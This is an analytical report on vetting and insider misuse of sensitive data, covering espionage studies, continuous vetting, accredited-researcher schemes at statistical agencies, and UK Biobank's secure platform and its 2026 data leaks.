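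According to *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), guidance from CPNI's successor, NPSA, employees who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out three-quarters of insider acts. Their loyalties changed later, and many had worked for the organisation for some years before they took an opportunity to misuse their access.

The figure depends on reconstructing what people intended years earlier. People who have been caught have a reason to claim they joined in good faith, and the study could not include anyone who wasn't caught. The remaining quarter may not all have been infiltrators, because investigators may sometimes have been unable to tell what someone had intended.

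Jaros and colleagues found an even larger majority in the US. They work with PERSEREC, the defence department's research centre on personnel security. They examined 83 people who took defence information or equipment without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately from public sources, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

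Jaros and colleagues counted nine of the 83 as having sought a particular job in order to steal, and found no evidence that the other 74 (89%) had. This doesn't show that the 74 joined in good faith, because newspapers and court papers may not have recorded their motives. But the count of nine may also be too high, because it included people who refused promotions to keep their access, which an employee could do after joining honestly.

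### Who spied, and why

Herbig's study, also for PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest include people who defected, died or received immunity, though the evidence against them was clear. The table groups them by when they began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
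| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by someone else | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Main motive: grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the 209 held a clearance when they began, so an official had judged them trustworthy. Another 62 had no clearance, so their cases don't show whether cleared people change. Of these 62, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, which is the most serious form of onward sharing. Others passed on unclassified material or relied on memories from an earlier job.

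Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87. An investigator who looks for suspicious foreign contacts can miss future volunteers, who may not have made any when they apply. Even among the recruits, a friend or relative approached 30, and a foreign intelligence service approached the other 57.

Benjamin Bishop appears to have turned to misuse only after he was approved. He was a retired army lieutenant colonel, working as a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. He was 59 and she was 27. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information on subjects that included nuclear war plans. The rules required him to disclose the relationship, but he changed her name on the form to a man's. The relationship did not exist when he first applied for a clearance, so investigators could not have found it then.

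Herbig also looked for personal trouble in the six months before people began spying. Sixty-eight of the 209 reportedly had problems with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 had started an affair. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying for 16 people, and a conflict at work or with someone they knew for another 16. These groups may overlap, and the records have many gaps. Jaros and colleagues similarly found that a setback at work, such as being demoted or refused leave, contributed to the decision in 20 of their 83 cases.

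These figures make it plausible that events after approval lead some people to misuse data or models. They do not show that debt or divorce is a useful warning sign, because neither study has a comparison group from the many people who must have gone through the same troubles and stayed honest.

### Good intentions and hidden weaknesses

People who join without malicious intent may already differ from their colleagues. Herbig describes a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University comparison of spies and computer saboteurs. Most of the spies and saboteurs had predispositions that added to the risk, such as chronic resentment, poor reactions to stress or a habit of hiding rule violations. Stressful events then made an attack more likely, but people with different temperaments reacted differently to the same events.

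On this account, an employee who steals after a demotion has formed a new intention, but may have long had a tendency to hold on to grievances, which a good reference might have mentioned. The three-quarters figure therefore implies that checks for existing plans would have failed in those cases. Checks for a tendency could still have worked, though the studies of lawyers and integrity tests suggest that such checks are weak.

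### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins is the best-known cleared scientist accused of using his access to harm the public. His case shows how hard it is to tell whether someone changed after approval or whether vetting missed a warning. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He developed anthrax vaccines and looked after a flask of spores that investigators believed was the source of the anthrax in the letters.

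Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and maintained that he had acted alone. It cited genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in his flask, the unusually long evenings he spent in the laboratory before the mailings, and his troubled mental state.

A panel of mostly psychiatrists then read Ivins's sealed medical records with a federal judge's permission. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's report, which became public in 2011, argued that he should never have received a clearance. He had been obsessed with a sorority for decades, had broken into its houses, and had stolen a laboratory notebook from a member. He had seen a psychiatrist before the Army hired him. In 2000 he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. The panel thought the Army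 could have found much of his disqualifying history if anyone had looked into it.

If the panel was right, vetting could have caught Ivins, because his problems were already there in 1980 and the checks missed them. But the panel read his file knowing what the FBI had accused him of, and that knowledge makes almost any troubled life look more ominous. An official in 1980 would have had to refuse him because of a danger that, by the FBI's own account, led to no attack for 21 years. Refusing people on that basis would also have excluded many with psychiatric histories who never harmed anybody.

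There are also serious doubts about whether he did it. No court tested the evidence, and searches of his home and cars found no anthrax. Other scientists had access to the flask or to samples from it. The FBI had previously pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government cleared him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014, GAO criticised the validation and statistical analysis of the FBI's genetic tests.

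These doubts affect what the case can show about vetting. If Ivins was guilty, he had a history that should have worried the Army before the mass poisoning. If he was innocent, a man with that history worked with anthrax for decades without using it as a weapon, and a stricter check would have deprived the Army of an experienced vaccine researcher without preventing an attack.

Official advisers disagreed about how far laboratories should go in response. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability programme for everyone who works with dangerous pathogens. It saw little evidence that such programmes identify people who will do harm, and preferred to strengthen leadership and colleagues' willingness to raise concerns. But in 2012 the government issued rules that require laboratories working with the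 most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards.

### Why good vetting leaves mostly people who turned

The British figure leaves out everyone the entry checks stopped, so it cannot show that the checks fail, even though three-quarters of insiders had nothing to hide when they joined. Vetting that works well against infiltrators keeps them out of the data, and the remaining insiders will mostly be people who changed after they joined.

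The table gives three invented organisations. In each, 75 employees turn to misuse after joining, and 25 infiltrators get in.

| Infiltrators who apply | Stopped by vetting | Admitted | Employees who turn later | Share of insiders who turned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 975 | 25 | 75 | 75% |

Vetting stops no infiltrators in the first organisation and 97.5% of them in the third, but a study of insiders who misused their access would find that three-quarters turned to misuse after approval in both. If vetting stopped every infiltrator, that share would rise to 100%, so a high share is not evidence that vetting fails.

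If an organisation already has 100 insiders of this kind, stopping the remaining infiltrators would prevent at most 25 of them. In the American theft cases, the corresponding share is nine out of 83, or 11%. Better detection of hostile applicants can therefore prevent only a small part of the misuse that currently gets through, however much the existing checks achieve. If checks on temperament worked, they could prevent more.

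Herbig describes one infiltrator whom vetting appears to have stopped. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American in Shanghai, a total of $70,000 to seek a government job that would give him access to secrets. He failed the State Department's entrance examination twice and then applied to the CIA. He lied on the application about his foreign contacts and travel, and the FBI arrested him in June 2010 after his final interviews. Herbig thinks the CIA probably realized he was lying well before that.

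Others had already agreed to spy when they were approved for access to secrets. Cuba's intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 they travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Kendall Myers also agreed to spy for Cuba before he obtained the State Department post and clearances that gave him access to secrets. He and his wife spied for three decades.

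Careers this long suggest that the recorded share of infiltrators may be too low. Someone trained by a foreign service from the start may be harder to catch than an employee who steals files in anger. Jaros and colleagues included only people who were convicted or pleaded guilty, so their data would leave out infiltrators who fled or were never suspected.

### What refused applicants could tell us

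Agencies could learn more about the value of entry checks by publishing why they refuse people, since a single total doesn't separate refusals by reason. Refusing an applicant for concealing payments from a foreign government is some evidence that vetting stopped an infiltrator, but refusing one for unpaid debts is much weaker evidence, because most people in debt would never sell secrets.

It is harder to know how refused applicants would have behaved with access. Some win a clearance on appeal, and researchers could compare their later conduct with that of similar people who were approved at once. A higher rate of violations among the appeal winners would suggest that the original concerns had some predictive value. A similar rate would be harder to interpret, because people who win on appeal are probably the least risky of those an agency first refused.

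Espionage is too rare to show whether vetting works. In Herbig's latest group, 37 people held a clearance when they began spying, or about 1.4 a year. If four million people hold clearances, that is roughly one known new spy per 2.8 million holders each year. Even if refused applicants were ten times as likely to spy, giving 10,000 of them access and following them for ten years would reveal only about 0.4 spies on average, too few to support a conclusion. Researchers would have to count lesser breaches instead, such as taking papers home or hiding a foreign contact, though these may have different causes from espionage.

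Even complete data on refusals would leave out the people who never applied. A foreign intelligence service that expects a background investigation to expose its agent may not send one, and may try to recruit an existing employee instead. Entry checks would then have kept infiltrators away, but some of the threat would now come from existing employees.

### Checking again after approval

The obvious response to people who change is to check them again. For decades the US government generally aimed to reinvestigate holders of Top Secret clearances every five years and holders of Secret clearances every ten. Continuous vetting avoids these long gaps by automatically searching criminal, financial and other records and alerting officials when something new appears. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in continuous vetting.

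The main advantage of automated record checks is speed. Of the 79 thieves whose careers Jaros and colleagues could measure, 32 were arrested within two years of starting. Someone who steals for two years, beginning at a random point in a five-year cycle, has only a 40% chance of facing a scheduled recheck in that time. An automated search can report an arrest or an unpaid debt soon after it enters the records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, has publicised cases in which it received alerts about serious criminal charges years before the next scheduled investigation. These cases show that the agency learns of arrests sooner, but not that the people concerned would have gone on to misuse information.

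How much misuse continuous vetting could prevent depends on how often misusers leave a record that it searches. In the 83 theft cases, 25 people showed behaviour before their arrest that matched the clearance guideline on crime, and 21 showed behaviour that matched the one on money. These groups may overlap, so between 25 and 46 people had at least one of these problems. Not every such problem produces a court or credit record, and some may have begun after the theft did. But public sources probably missed some debts that a credit report would show.

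The evidence on debt is also inconsistent. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for a third of the spies, whereas Jaros and colleagues concluded that thieves who wanted money were mostly greedy rather than short of it. Credit reports reveal missed payments better than they reveal greed. Forty-four of Herbig's 209 spies showed unexplained wealth while they were spying, but a spy who pays off a loan with a foreign government's money may look more creditworthy.

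Almost everyone in the theft study also showed behaviour of concern under the guidelines on personal conduct and on handling protected information. Jaros and colleagues point out that this does little to help prevention, because the behaviour was often the crime itself. Once an employee has taken secret papers home, it is probably too late to intervene.

Some rechecks have worked. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995. The result prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, which led to his arrest 13 months after the test. Polygraphs can expose people despite their poor record as a mass screening tool.

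Aaron Alexis, a defence contractor's employee who shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had also kept his clearance through repeated background investigations. Less than a month before the attack, he had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health. Although his crime was not misuse of information, it exposed the same weakness, in that people around him knew things that had not reached the officials responsible for his clearance.

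This happened again after continuous vetting was in place. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents with an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Superiors had warned him twice in 2022 about his interest in intelligence he did not need for his job. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had failed to fully report what they knew. An automated search of court and credit records could not have found a warning that stayed inside his unit.

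Colleagues may therefore notice changes that databases miss. In 32 of the 83 theft cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty-one of the thieves had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing. These numbers may overstate how often colleagues notice and report such behaviour, because a report can lead to a thief being caught and so included in the study. Herbig cites a 1994 opinion poll in which Americans were evenly split between reporting a co-worker's security violation at once and first asking the person to stop. Later interviews suggested that people would report more readily if the behaviour was serious and clearly connected to security. Asking them to report a colleague's drinking or divorce will probably produce fewer reports.

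Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If an annual search wrongly flags 1% of honest people, and each year's errors are independent, about 10% of honest people will be flagged at least once in ten years. NPSA warns that no single indicator is likely to identify an insider reliably, and that even several worrying signs together may have an innocent explanation.

Taking away a person's access can provoke misuse. Brian Orr, a civilian engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011. He then retired, taking technical data about the network that controls military satellites, and later sold the data to an undercover FBI agent. Jaros and colleagues list a revoked clearance among the workplace events that preceded theft. An organisation that acts on an alert therefore needs to have closed the person's accounts and recovered any copies by the time it tells them they have lost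 access.

A data archive can avoid some of these problems because most researchers do not need access for an entire career. Suppose one approved person in 10,000 turns to deliberate misuse each year. The risk from each person is about one in 500 over a 20-year career with constant access, but only one in 10,000 for a project that ends after one year. Closing access when the project ends removes the later risk, provided the researcher has not kept a copy, and nobody has to predict who will change.

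## Accredited researchers in statistical agencies

The people who run research facilities for statistical offices worry more about researchers rushing their work than about spies. Their schemes combine vetting of researchers with a closed computer system and a check on every result. They report hardly any malicious misuse, but because every researcher is subject to all three safeguards, it is hard to tell which of them prevents misuse.

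### From application to published result

An economist who wants to study wages with confidential British records needs two approvals, one as a researcher and one for the project. According to Green and Ritchie, in 2002 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) still gave access to business data under a 1947 act that provided only for published totals, so lawful access took extensive negotiation. A 2007 act created the "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for people, projects, computer systems and results.

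To become accredited, a researcher needs either a degree that included a good deal of mathematics or statistics, or several years of quantitative research experience. The researcher then takes a course on data security and on how published tables can identify people, takes a test, and signs an agreement. The UK Data Service, a national archive of social and economic data, also requires the researcher's institution to countersign, according to its *Licence compliance policy* (2026). ONS publishes the names of the people it accredits. Accreditation doesn't involve fingerprinting or questions about debts. ADRN, an earlier British network, required researchers to be "fit and proper", but its *Breaches Policy and procedures* (2015) explains that this meant, among other things, agreeing to the terms of use with the support of a legal representative of their employer.

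To approve a project, ONS requires a legal basis, a public benefit and the data owner's consent. A panel or a designated official decides whether the project meets these requirements. Applicants in Northern Ireland also need ethical approval and must commit to publishing. They then see only an extract prepared for their project, according to *Administrative Data Research Northern Ireland (ADR NI)*.

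The economist works on records without names inside the ONS Secure Research Service. ONS allows access only from approved places in the UK and monitors use continuously. Other facilities use different controls. SCADR's *Keeping data safe* describes keystroke monitoring at the Scottish facilities. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) mentions a French centre that sends out locked-down terminals that let researchers connect from any country.

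When the economist wants to publish a table, staff check whether it could identify a person or a firm, and release it only if it passes. ADR UK, a partnership that opens government records to researchers, reports in *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) that ONS moved to a single level of clearance in 2024 to speed up these checks.

### Special sworn status in the United States

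The US Census Bureau gives approved outsiders "special sworn status", which legally treats them as temporary staff bound by the same confidentiality rules as its employees. The two schemes are similar except in how they check researchers and where the researchers work.

| | UK accredited researcher | US special sworn status |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Quantitative degree or experience | Backing from a US institution; residence in the US for 36 of the past 60 months |
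| Check on the person | Course and test | Fingerprints, background form, interview and online training |
| Promise | Signed agreement | Lifelong oath |
| Place of work | Approved setting in the UK, which may be the researcher's office | Secure facility without phone or internet |
| Results | Staff check them before release | Staff check them before release |

British researchers can also reuse their accreditation, which ONS says may give them access to other secure facilities. The Census Bureau, by contrast, investigates a researcher only after it has approved a project.

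Comparable breach records from the two countries would allow a rough test of the background investigation. If British researchers broke the rules no more often than American ones, it would be hard to argue that fingerprints and interviews prevent much ordinary misuse. A lower American rate would be harder to interpret, because the stricter American room might be the reason.

### What the agencies record

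British sources provide the denominator for a violation rate, which is the number of accredited researchers or projects. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,900 are active at any time on some 800 projects. ONS counted 868 projects in July 2026, 254 of which had begun in the previous twelve months. Its quarterly figures count projects but not breaches, though ONS policy provides for a published document on how it investigates breaches.

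The UK Data Service sorts breaches into procedural, civil and criminal, and says that most breaches involving its most sensitive data are procedural, though it doesn't give a number. The procedural category covers more than harmless slips. It includes working from an unsuitable place, taking a prohibited item into a secure room, and copying data from the screen with the intention of removing them.

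A breach's category also depends on the data. The policy gives sharing downloadable files with unauthorised people as an example of a procedural breach, but treats sharing the most sensitive data as a possible crime. A single breach can also fall into both categories. Taking results out of the system without permission breaks procedure, and may also be a criminal offence if personal information goes with them. Even if most breaches are classed as procedural, that doesn't show that most were accidents, or that no personal information reached an outsider. A useful log would record separately whether each breach was an accident and whether personal information got out.

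New Zealand has come closer to such a log. In *Breaches of IDI policy*, Beagle (2018) asked the national statistical office, Stats NZ, for every breach of the access rules for its Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a large research database of linked records about people in New Zealand. Beagle, who chaired the NZ Council for Civil Liberties, asked which rule each person had broken, whether they were staff, contractors or outsiders, why they did it, how Stats NZ responded, and how long the breach lasted before anyone noticed. Stats NZ replied with a table of breaches.

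Beagle asked about the delay between a breach and its discovery, which most data holders don't report. Knowing it would help readers judge how many breaches are still undiscovered. If half of all breaches take more than a year to discover, a count of those committed in the past year will miss at least half of them. *IDI Security policies and audits*, a follow-up request by Ryan, cites an annual audit of the Data Lab, the secure system in which researchers use the database. Such audits could find breaches that nobody had reported, which NIH had no systematic way to do for its downloaded genomic files.

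### Managing researchers instead of policing them

Felix Ritchie, who set up the ONS research facility, has argued for years that agencies misunderstand the people they admit. In *Effective Researcher Management* (2010), Desai and Ritchie contrasted "data management", in which the agency treats users as a risk and gives them a file it has already made safe, with "researcher management", in which it trains them and asks for their cooperation. Ritchie and Welpton develop the case in detail in *Addressing the human factor in data access*.

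They criticize what they call policing, in which the agency lists the rules and the penalties, doesn't reveal how much it can monitor, and assumes that researchers will obey only the rules it can check. They see why this appeals to officials, since it requires no knowledge of research and settles in advance who is to blame. The agency also bears the risk of a leak while society gets the benefit of the research, so the agency loses little by being cautious. Academic work on disclosure adds to the caution because it usually assumes an "intruder" who is determined to identify somebody and has unlimited time and a second database to match against.

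Ritchie and Welpton reply that in fifty years of research access there is no evidence of malicious misuse by accredited researchers. Accidental misuse does happen regularly, as does deliberate rule-breaking by researchers who want to make their work easier, not to expose anyone. A course about intruders therefore seems to the researchers taking it to be about other people. Worse, a system built to stop intruders is slow and irritating, and the irritation drives people to get round it.

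Under the alternative approach, the agency should make the safe way of working the easiest, because people take the easiest route. The approach also draws on policing research, which suggests that people obey rules more readily when they think the rules are fair and the enforcers reasonable. It relies on peer pressure too, since one person's misconduct could close a facility to everybody, and in a small field colleagues would soon work out who was responsible. The UK Data Service, for example, can suspend a whole institution for a year when one researcher breaches its security requirements.

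The ONS facility adopted this approach during its first year, after its original training sessions had antagonised researchers. Trainers began telling people that they would probably make mistakes and that what mattered was not repeating them. They rewarded those who owned up. They also admitted that staff could not watch everyone continually without making the system unusable, and explained how someone might get away with abuse. Ritchie and Welpton report that this worked, although they concede that it sounds like a terrible idea. They say researchers confessed to mistakes and occasionally reported each other for minor infringements. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab, which opened in 2011, took over the method and used it with about 600 researchers and a small staff.

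They also rely on self-interest. A researcher who expects to need data for decades has a reason to protect their access to it. Suppose that access saves a researcher 20 days of work a year, and that a forbidden shortcut would save one day. Someone with 20 years of research ahead would lose 400 days of savings if they lost access, so the shortcut isn't worth taking if the chance of that is above one in 400. For a student who will leave research in a year, the threshold is one in 20. The incentive is therefore weakest among people who are about to leave research. The appeal to self-interest is also hard to reconcile with their other claim, that researchers don't weigh risks rationally.

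### How good the evidence is

The fifty-year claim comes without a count of researchers or investigations. The Secure Lab gives some idea of how much a clean record could show. If 600 people used it for three years without a malicious case, and every such case would have come to light, one could be 95% confident that fewer than one researcher in 600 turned malicious each year. Among ONS's 1,900 active researchers today, that could still mean up to about three a year. If only one case in ten came to light, it could mean up to about 30. The record of all research access over fifty years must cover far more people, but even a record that long can't rule out misuse that leaves no trace.

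Pesta's case and the UK Biobank records advertised in China have since weakened the claim as it applies outside statistical agencies. But NIH and UK Biobank, unlike ONS, had let researchers download the data, so Ritchie and Welpton could fairly argue that these cases support their view of how to design a scheme.

The evidence that friendly training changes behaviour is weaker. Ritchie and Welpton call their observations of the Secure Lab anecdotal. They give no breach counts from before and after the ONS facility changed its course, and the change came so early that staff and researchers were also still learning to use a new system. Ritchie was assessing a method he had helped to design. The account may still be right, and the people who ran the training were well placed to notice whether trainees were hostile, but they could not have observed mistakes that researchers kept to themselves.

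Even good data on breaches might mislead here, because the approach encourages researchers to admit their mistakes. Suppose researchers at a strict facility make 100 mistakes a year and admit to ten, while those at a friendly one make 50 and admit to 30. The friendly facility would record three times as many breaches despite having half as many mistakes, so an agency that judged its managers by recorded breaches would punish the better manager.

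Ritchie and Welpton report, based on conversations with facility managers, that the two British facilities cost between a third and a tenth as much to run as comparable ones in other rich countries. If this is right, the approach is cheap, but that does not show it is safe. The approach may also be hard to sustain as the number of researchers grows. UK Data Service's *Supporting Access to Secure Data* (2018), a conference poster subtitled "Victims of our own success?", describes support for the Secure Lab as highly resource-intensive. The ideas under review included larger training classes, longer gaps before retraining, and reducing or eliminating checks on results.

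Their other example is a European survey of business innovation, whose data Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, sends to accredited researchers on disc. Eurostat used to blur every continuous variable in every record. A review in 2013 recommended blurring just one, in fewer than 1% of records, partly on the grounds that researchers would take better care of more useful data. That prediction is plausible, but Ritchie and Welpton do not report what researchers did with the more detailed files.

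Trust can also become an excuse for skipping formal steps. New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2025) released an inquiry into how agencies had protected personal information, including information that an outside organisation collected for the 2023 census. In its *Letter to Mr Mark Sowden*, then head of Stats NZ, the Commission criticised the agency's "high trust model" as inappropriate in the circumstances. Certificates of confidentiality were not in place, which limited what anyone could do afterwards, and the agency did not adequately address serious concerns that staff had raised. The case involved census contractors rather than trained researchers, so it does not refute Ritchie and Welpton, whose scheme requires training. But it does suggest that agencies need signed promises as well as good relations.

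British training serves both purposes, building goodwill and making ignorance harder to plead. The UK Data Service says its course is meant to stop researchers from relying on the defence that they reasonably believed a disclosure was lawful. Ritchie now puts more weight on the system around the researcher. In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, he and Green still blame ordinary behaviour for most failures, but argue that good governance depends mainly on layers of protection designed around predictable human limits. They want a secure research system to work like a reference library, where readers consult the books but do not take them home.

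### Which safeguard deserves the credit

Accreditation in Britain does not include a background investigation, so that cannot be why accredited researchers behave well, if they do. The remaining explanations could be training, the closed system, the check on results, the fear of losing access, and the possibility that hardly anyone who studies wages wants to reveal a stranger's private information.

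Data that researchers can take away provide some evidence for the last of these. IPUMS, an American archive of census records from many countries, reviews each applicant's project and affiliation and then licenses the data for use elsewhere. According to *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014), it refuses about a third of applications, and there have been only a few allegations of abuse of this general kind of data. So a scheme with no secure room also appears to have a good record. However, nobody monitors most of the computers where researchers use the data, so misuse could go unnoticed, and the archive removes much of the detail that would make misuse worthwhile.

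Shen and Vilhuber argue that technical measures cannot be evaluated or ranked separately from the arrangements around them. One reason is that agencies change several safeguards together. The UK Data Service asks users of its downloadable "safeguarded" files to register and accept a licence, with extra conditions for some datasets. For "controlled" data, it requires accreditation and training, and keeps the files in a secure system. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in 1,000 projects with downloaded files involve a breach, compared with two in 1,000 with controlled data. The table gives four explanations for the difference and the breach rate each predicts for the two combinations not observed, which are downloaded files with accreditation and the secure system without it.

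| Explanation | Trained and accredited, downloaded data | Registered only, secure system |
|---|---|---|
| Training and accreditation do all the work | 2 | 20 |
| The secure system does all the work | 20 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 20 | 20 |

All four fit the two observed rates equally well, so more years of the same records would not help the agency choose between them. To do that, it needs to observe one of the missing combinations.

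The UK Data Service may already have the people it needs to test the effect of training. Some accredited researchers presumably also download safeguarded files, and the service could compare how they and untrained users handle those files. A better test would follow the same researchers' downloads before and after the course, which would remove fixed differences between careful and careless people. A group who took the course a year later would show how much researchers improve through experience alone. Comparing how one person handles downloaded files with how they work in the secure system would test the effect of the system instead, though the data differ in sensitivity and breaches are much easier to see inside the system.

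The UK Data Service could check the downloads by asking a random sample of researchers to show where the files are and who can open them. Counting minor breaches would keep the sample to a few hundred people in each group, as in the comparison suggested for the EU scheme.

The other missing combination exists in a few places, where it is called "semi-trusted" access. *ReLEAF* (2026) describes schemes in which the data holder knows who the researchers are but does not examine their plans closely before letting them start. An early example, MORF, runs researchers' code on records from online courses in a secure environment. If audits of such schemes found no more misuse than in fully vetted ones, agencies could drop the slow review of plans wherever participants' consent does not limit the research. *ReLEAF* cites a study of several European countries where researchers could expect to wait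 about six months for a permit and another six for the data.

Training is the easiest of the safeguards to test, because the staff who check results see one type of mistake, submitting tables that have to be sent back, almost every time it happens. When an agency wants to change its training course, as the UK Data Service was considering in 2018, it could give the new version to a random half of new researchers and count how often checkers send back each group's tables. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% in the share of requests sent back would take about 1,350 requests from each group, or somewhat more because requests from the same researcher tend to be similar. The count would not include researchers who copied figures from the screen by hand.

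## Technical limits on copying and exporting health data

Statistical offices check each table before it leaves the secure room. Most large health databases began with a looser arrangement. The data holder vetted a researcher, signed a contract with the researcher's institution and handed over a copy of the data. The holder then relied on others to keep the copy safe, use it as agreed and delete it at the end.

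The alternative is to let researchers work on data that they cannot take away. UK Biobank has tried both arrangements, with the same participants' records and much the same checks on applicants. Careless researchers posted data online when they were allowed to take copies away. Under the arrangement meant to prevent this, people using borrowed logins apparently still took data out and offered them for sale.

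### How a secure research environment works

UK Biobank's version is its Research Analysis Platform, which the American company DNAnexus runs on servers in the UK. Researchers go through up to four steps on the platform, the last of which did not exist before the 2026 breach.

The first is logging in. The researcher registers with UK Biobank and, once approved, links that registration to a platform account. According to DNAnexus' *Frequently Asked Questions*, each registration can be linked to only one account, so in principle every action on the platform belongs to one approved person. UK Biobank later added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

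The researcher then opens a workspace, a private area that holds the files for one approved study. DNAnexus' *Key concepts* explains that researchers can share it only with people named on the same application. Researchers run their own software where the data is stored and pay for the computing power they use.

In the third step, the platform marks the files that UK Biobank supplies as non-downloadable, so researchers can open and analyse them but cannot save them to an outside computer.

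Researchers still have to take their results out to publish them. In the fourth step, each file they want to export goes into an airlock, a holding area where it is inspected before release. A person or a program checks the file for rows that each describe one participant and for counts so small that they might identify someone.

Blocking downloads does little to keep data from leaving a platform unless the platform also has an airlock, where files are checked before export. Anyone who can read a file can copy its contents into a new one, which the platform then treats as the researcher's own results.

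### Twelve years of downloads

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it relied on vetting and contracts. The oversight committee it set up after the 2026 sale listings describes the current checks. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff confirm that each researcher belongs to a recognised research organisation and run every name through sanctions software. The study must concern health and serve the public interest. UK Biobank calls some of this a background check, but the checks are meant to establish eligibility, and the committee mentions no interviews, references or credit reports.

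UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data. By mid-2024 it had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects, and about 1,500 institutions had permission to hold them. The contract required institutions to delete the data when a project ended, usually after three years. By June 2026 about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted it. In April 2026 about 1,200 other projects still held copies legitimately.

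Some of these copies ended up on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and a researcher who uploads a whole folder may include data files without noticing. In March 2026 the Guardian reported dozens of such exposures. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, and that one exposed dataset held millions of hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says there were hundreds of public leaks in the past year. These figures may count different things, since one notice can cover several files and one file can appear in several places.

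The exposed files contained no names, and UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without cooperating. The Guardian identified one volunteer who did cooperate. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that the volunteer gave a reporter their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter found their hospital diagnoses in the leaked data. A colleague or former partner would often know the same facts. The test is good evidence that an acquaintance could find someone's record, but weaker evidence that a stranger could identify participants in bulk.

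In *UKB-RAP* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, has since warned researchers that posting participant data with their code is a material breach of contract and will lead to sanctions. The oversight committee prefers removing the copies, so that researchers have nothing to upload by accident.

### A download ban without an export check

UK Biobank originally built the platform because its newest data was so large. Borfitz (2024), in *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*, explains that whole genome sequences for half a million people run to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, which few universities could store. The platform opened to all researchers in September 2021, and for nearly three years they could still download almost everything except the sequences.

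In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data. By the end of August it had changed the settings in thousands of existing workspaces so that nobody could download the original files. Researchers could still download records on individuals if they altered a file and saved it as a research result, although UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* tells them that they "cannot download" such records. The only safeguards against this were a rule and a training course.

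UK Biobank knew about this gap and began drawing up a specification for an automated export check in March 2025. That year it also agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would not go on the platform until such a check was in place. They evidently thought the existing controls were too weak for those records, yet hospital diagnoses remained available under the same controls. In March 2026, a month before the sale listings came to light, the medical privacy group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes.

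### The records offered for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that looked relevant. Nearly all offered either help with analysis or summary results that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer records on individual participants.

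UK Biobank could match the participant codes in each listing to the project that had received them. Within three days it had written to three institutions.

| Approved project | What UK Biobank examined | Explanation from the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Screenshots from the seller, whom staff approached as a buyer | A postgraduate used a registered colleague's login and exported the data |
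| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | A screenshot in the listing, and a dataset that belonged to a different project, in Shanghai | None that accounts for the screenshot |
| Tongji Hospital | An extract obtained by a contractor | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's login and exported the data |

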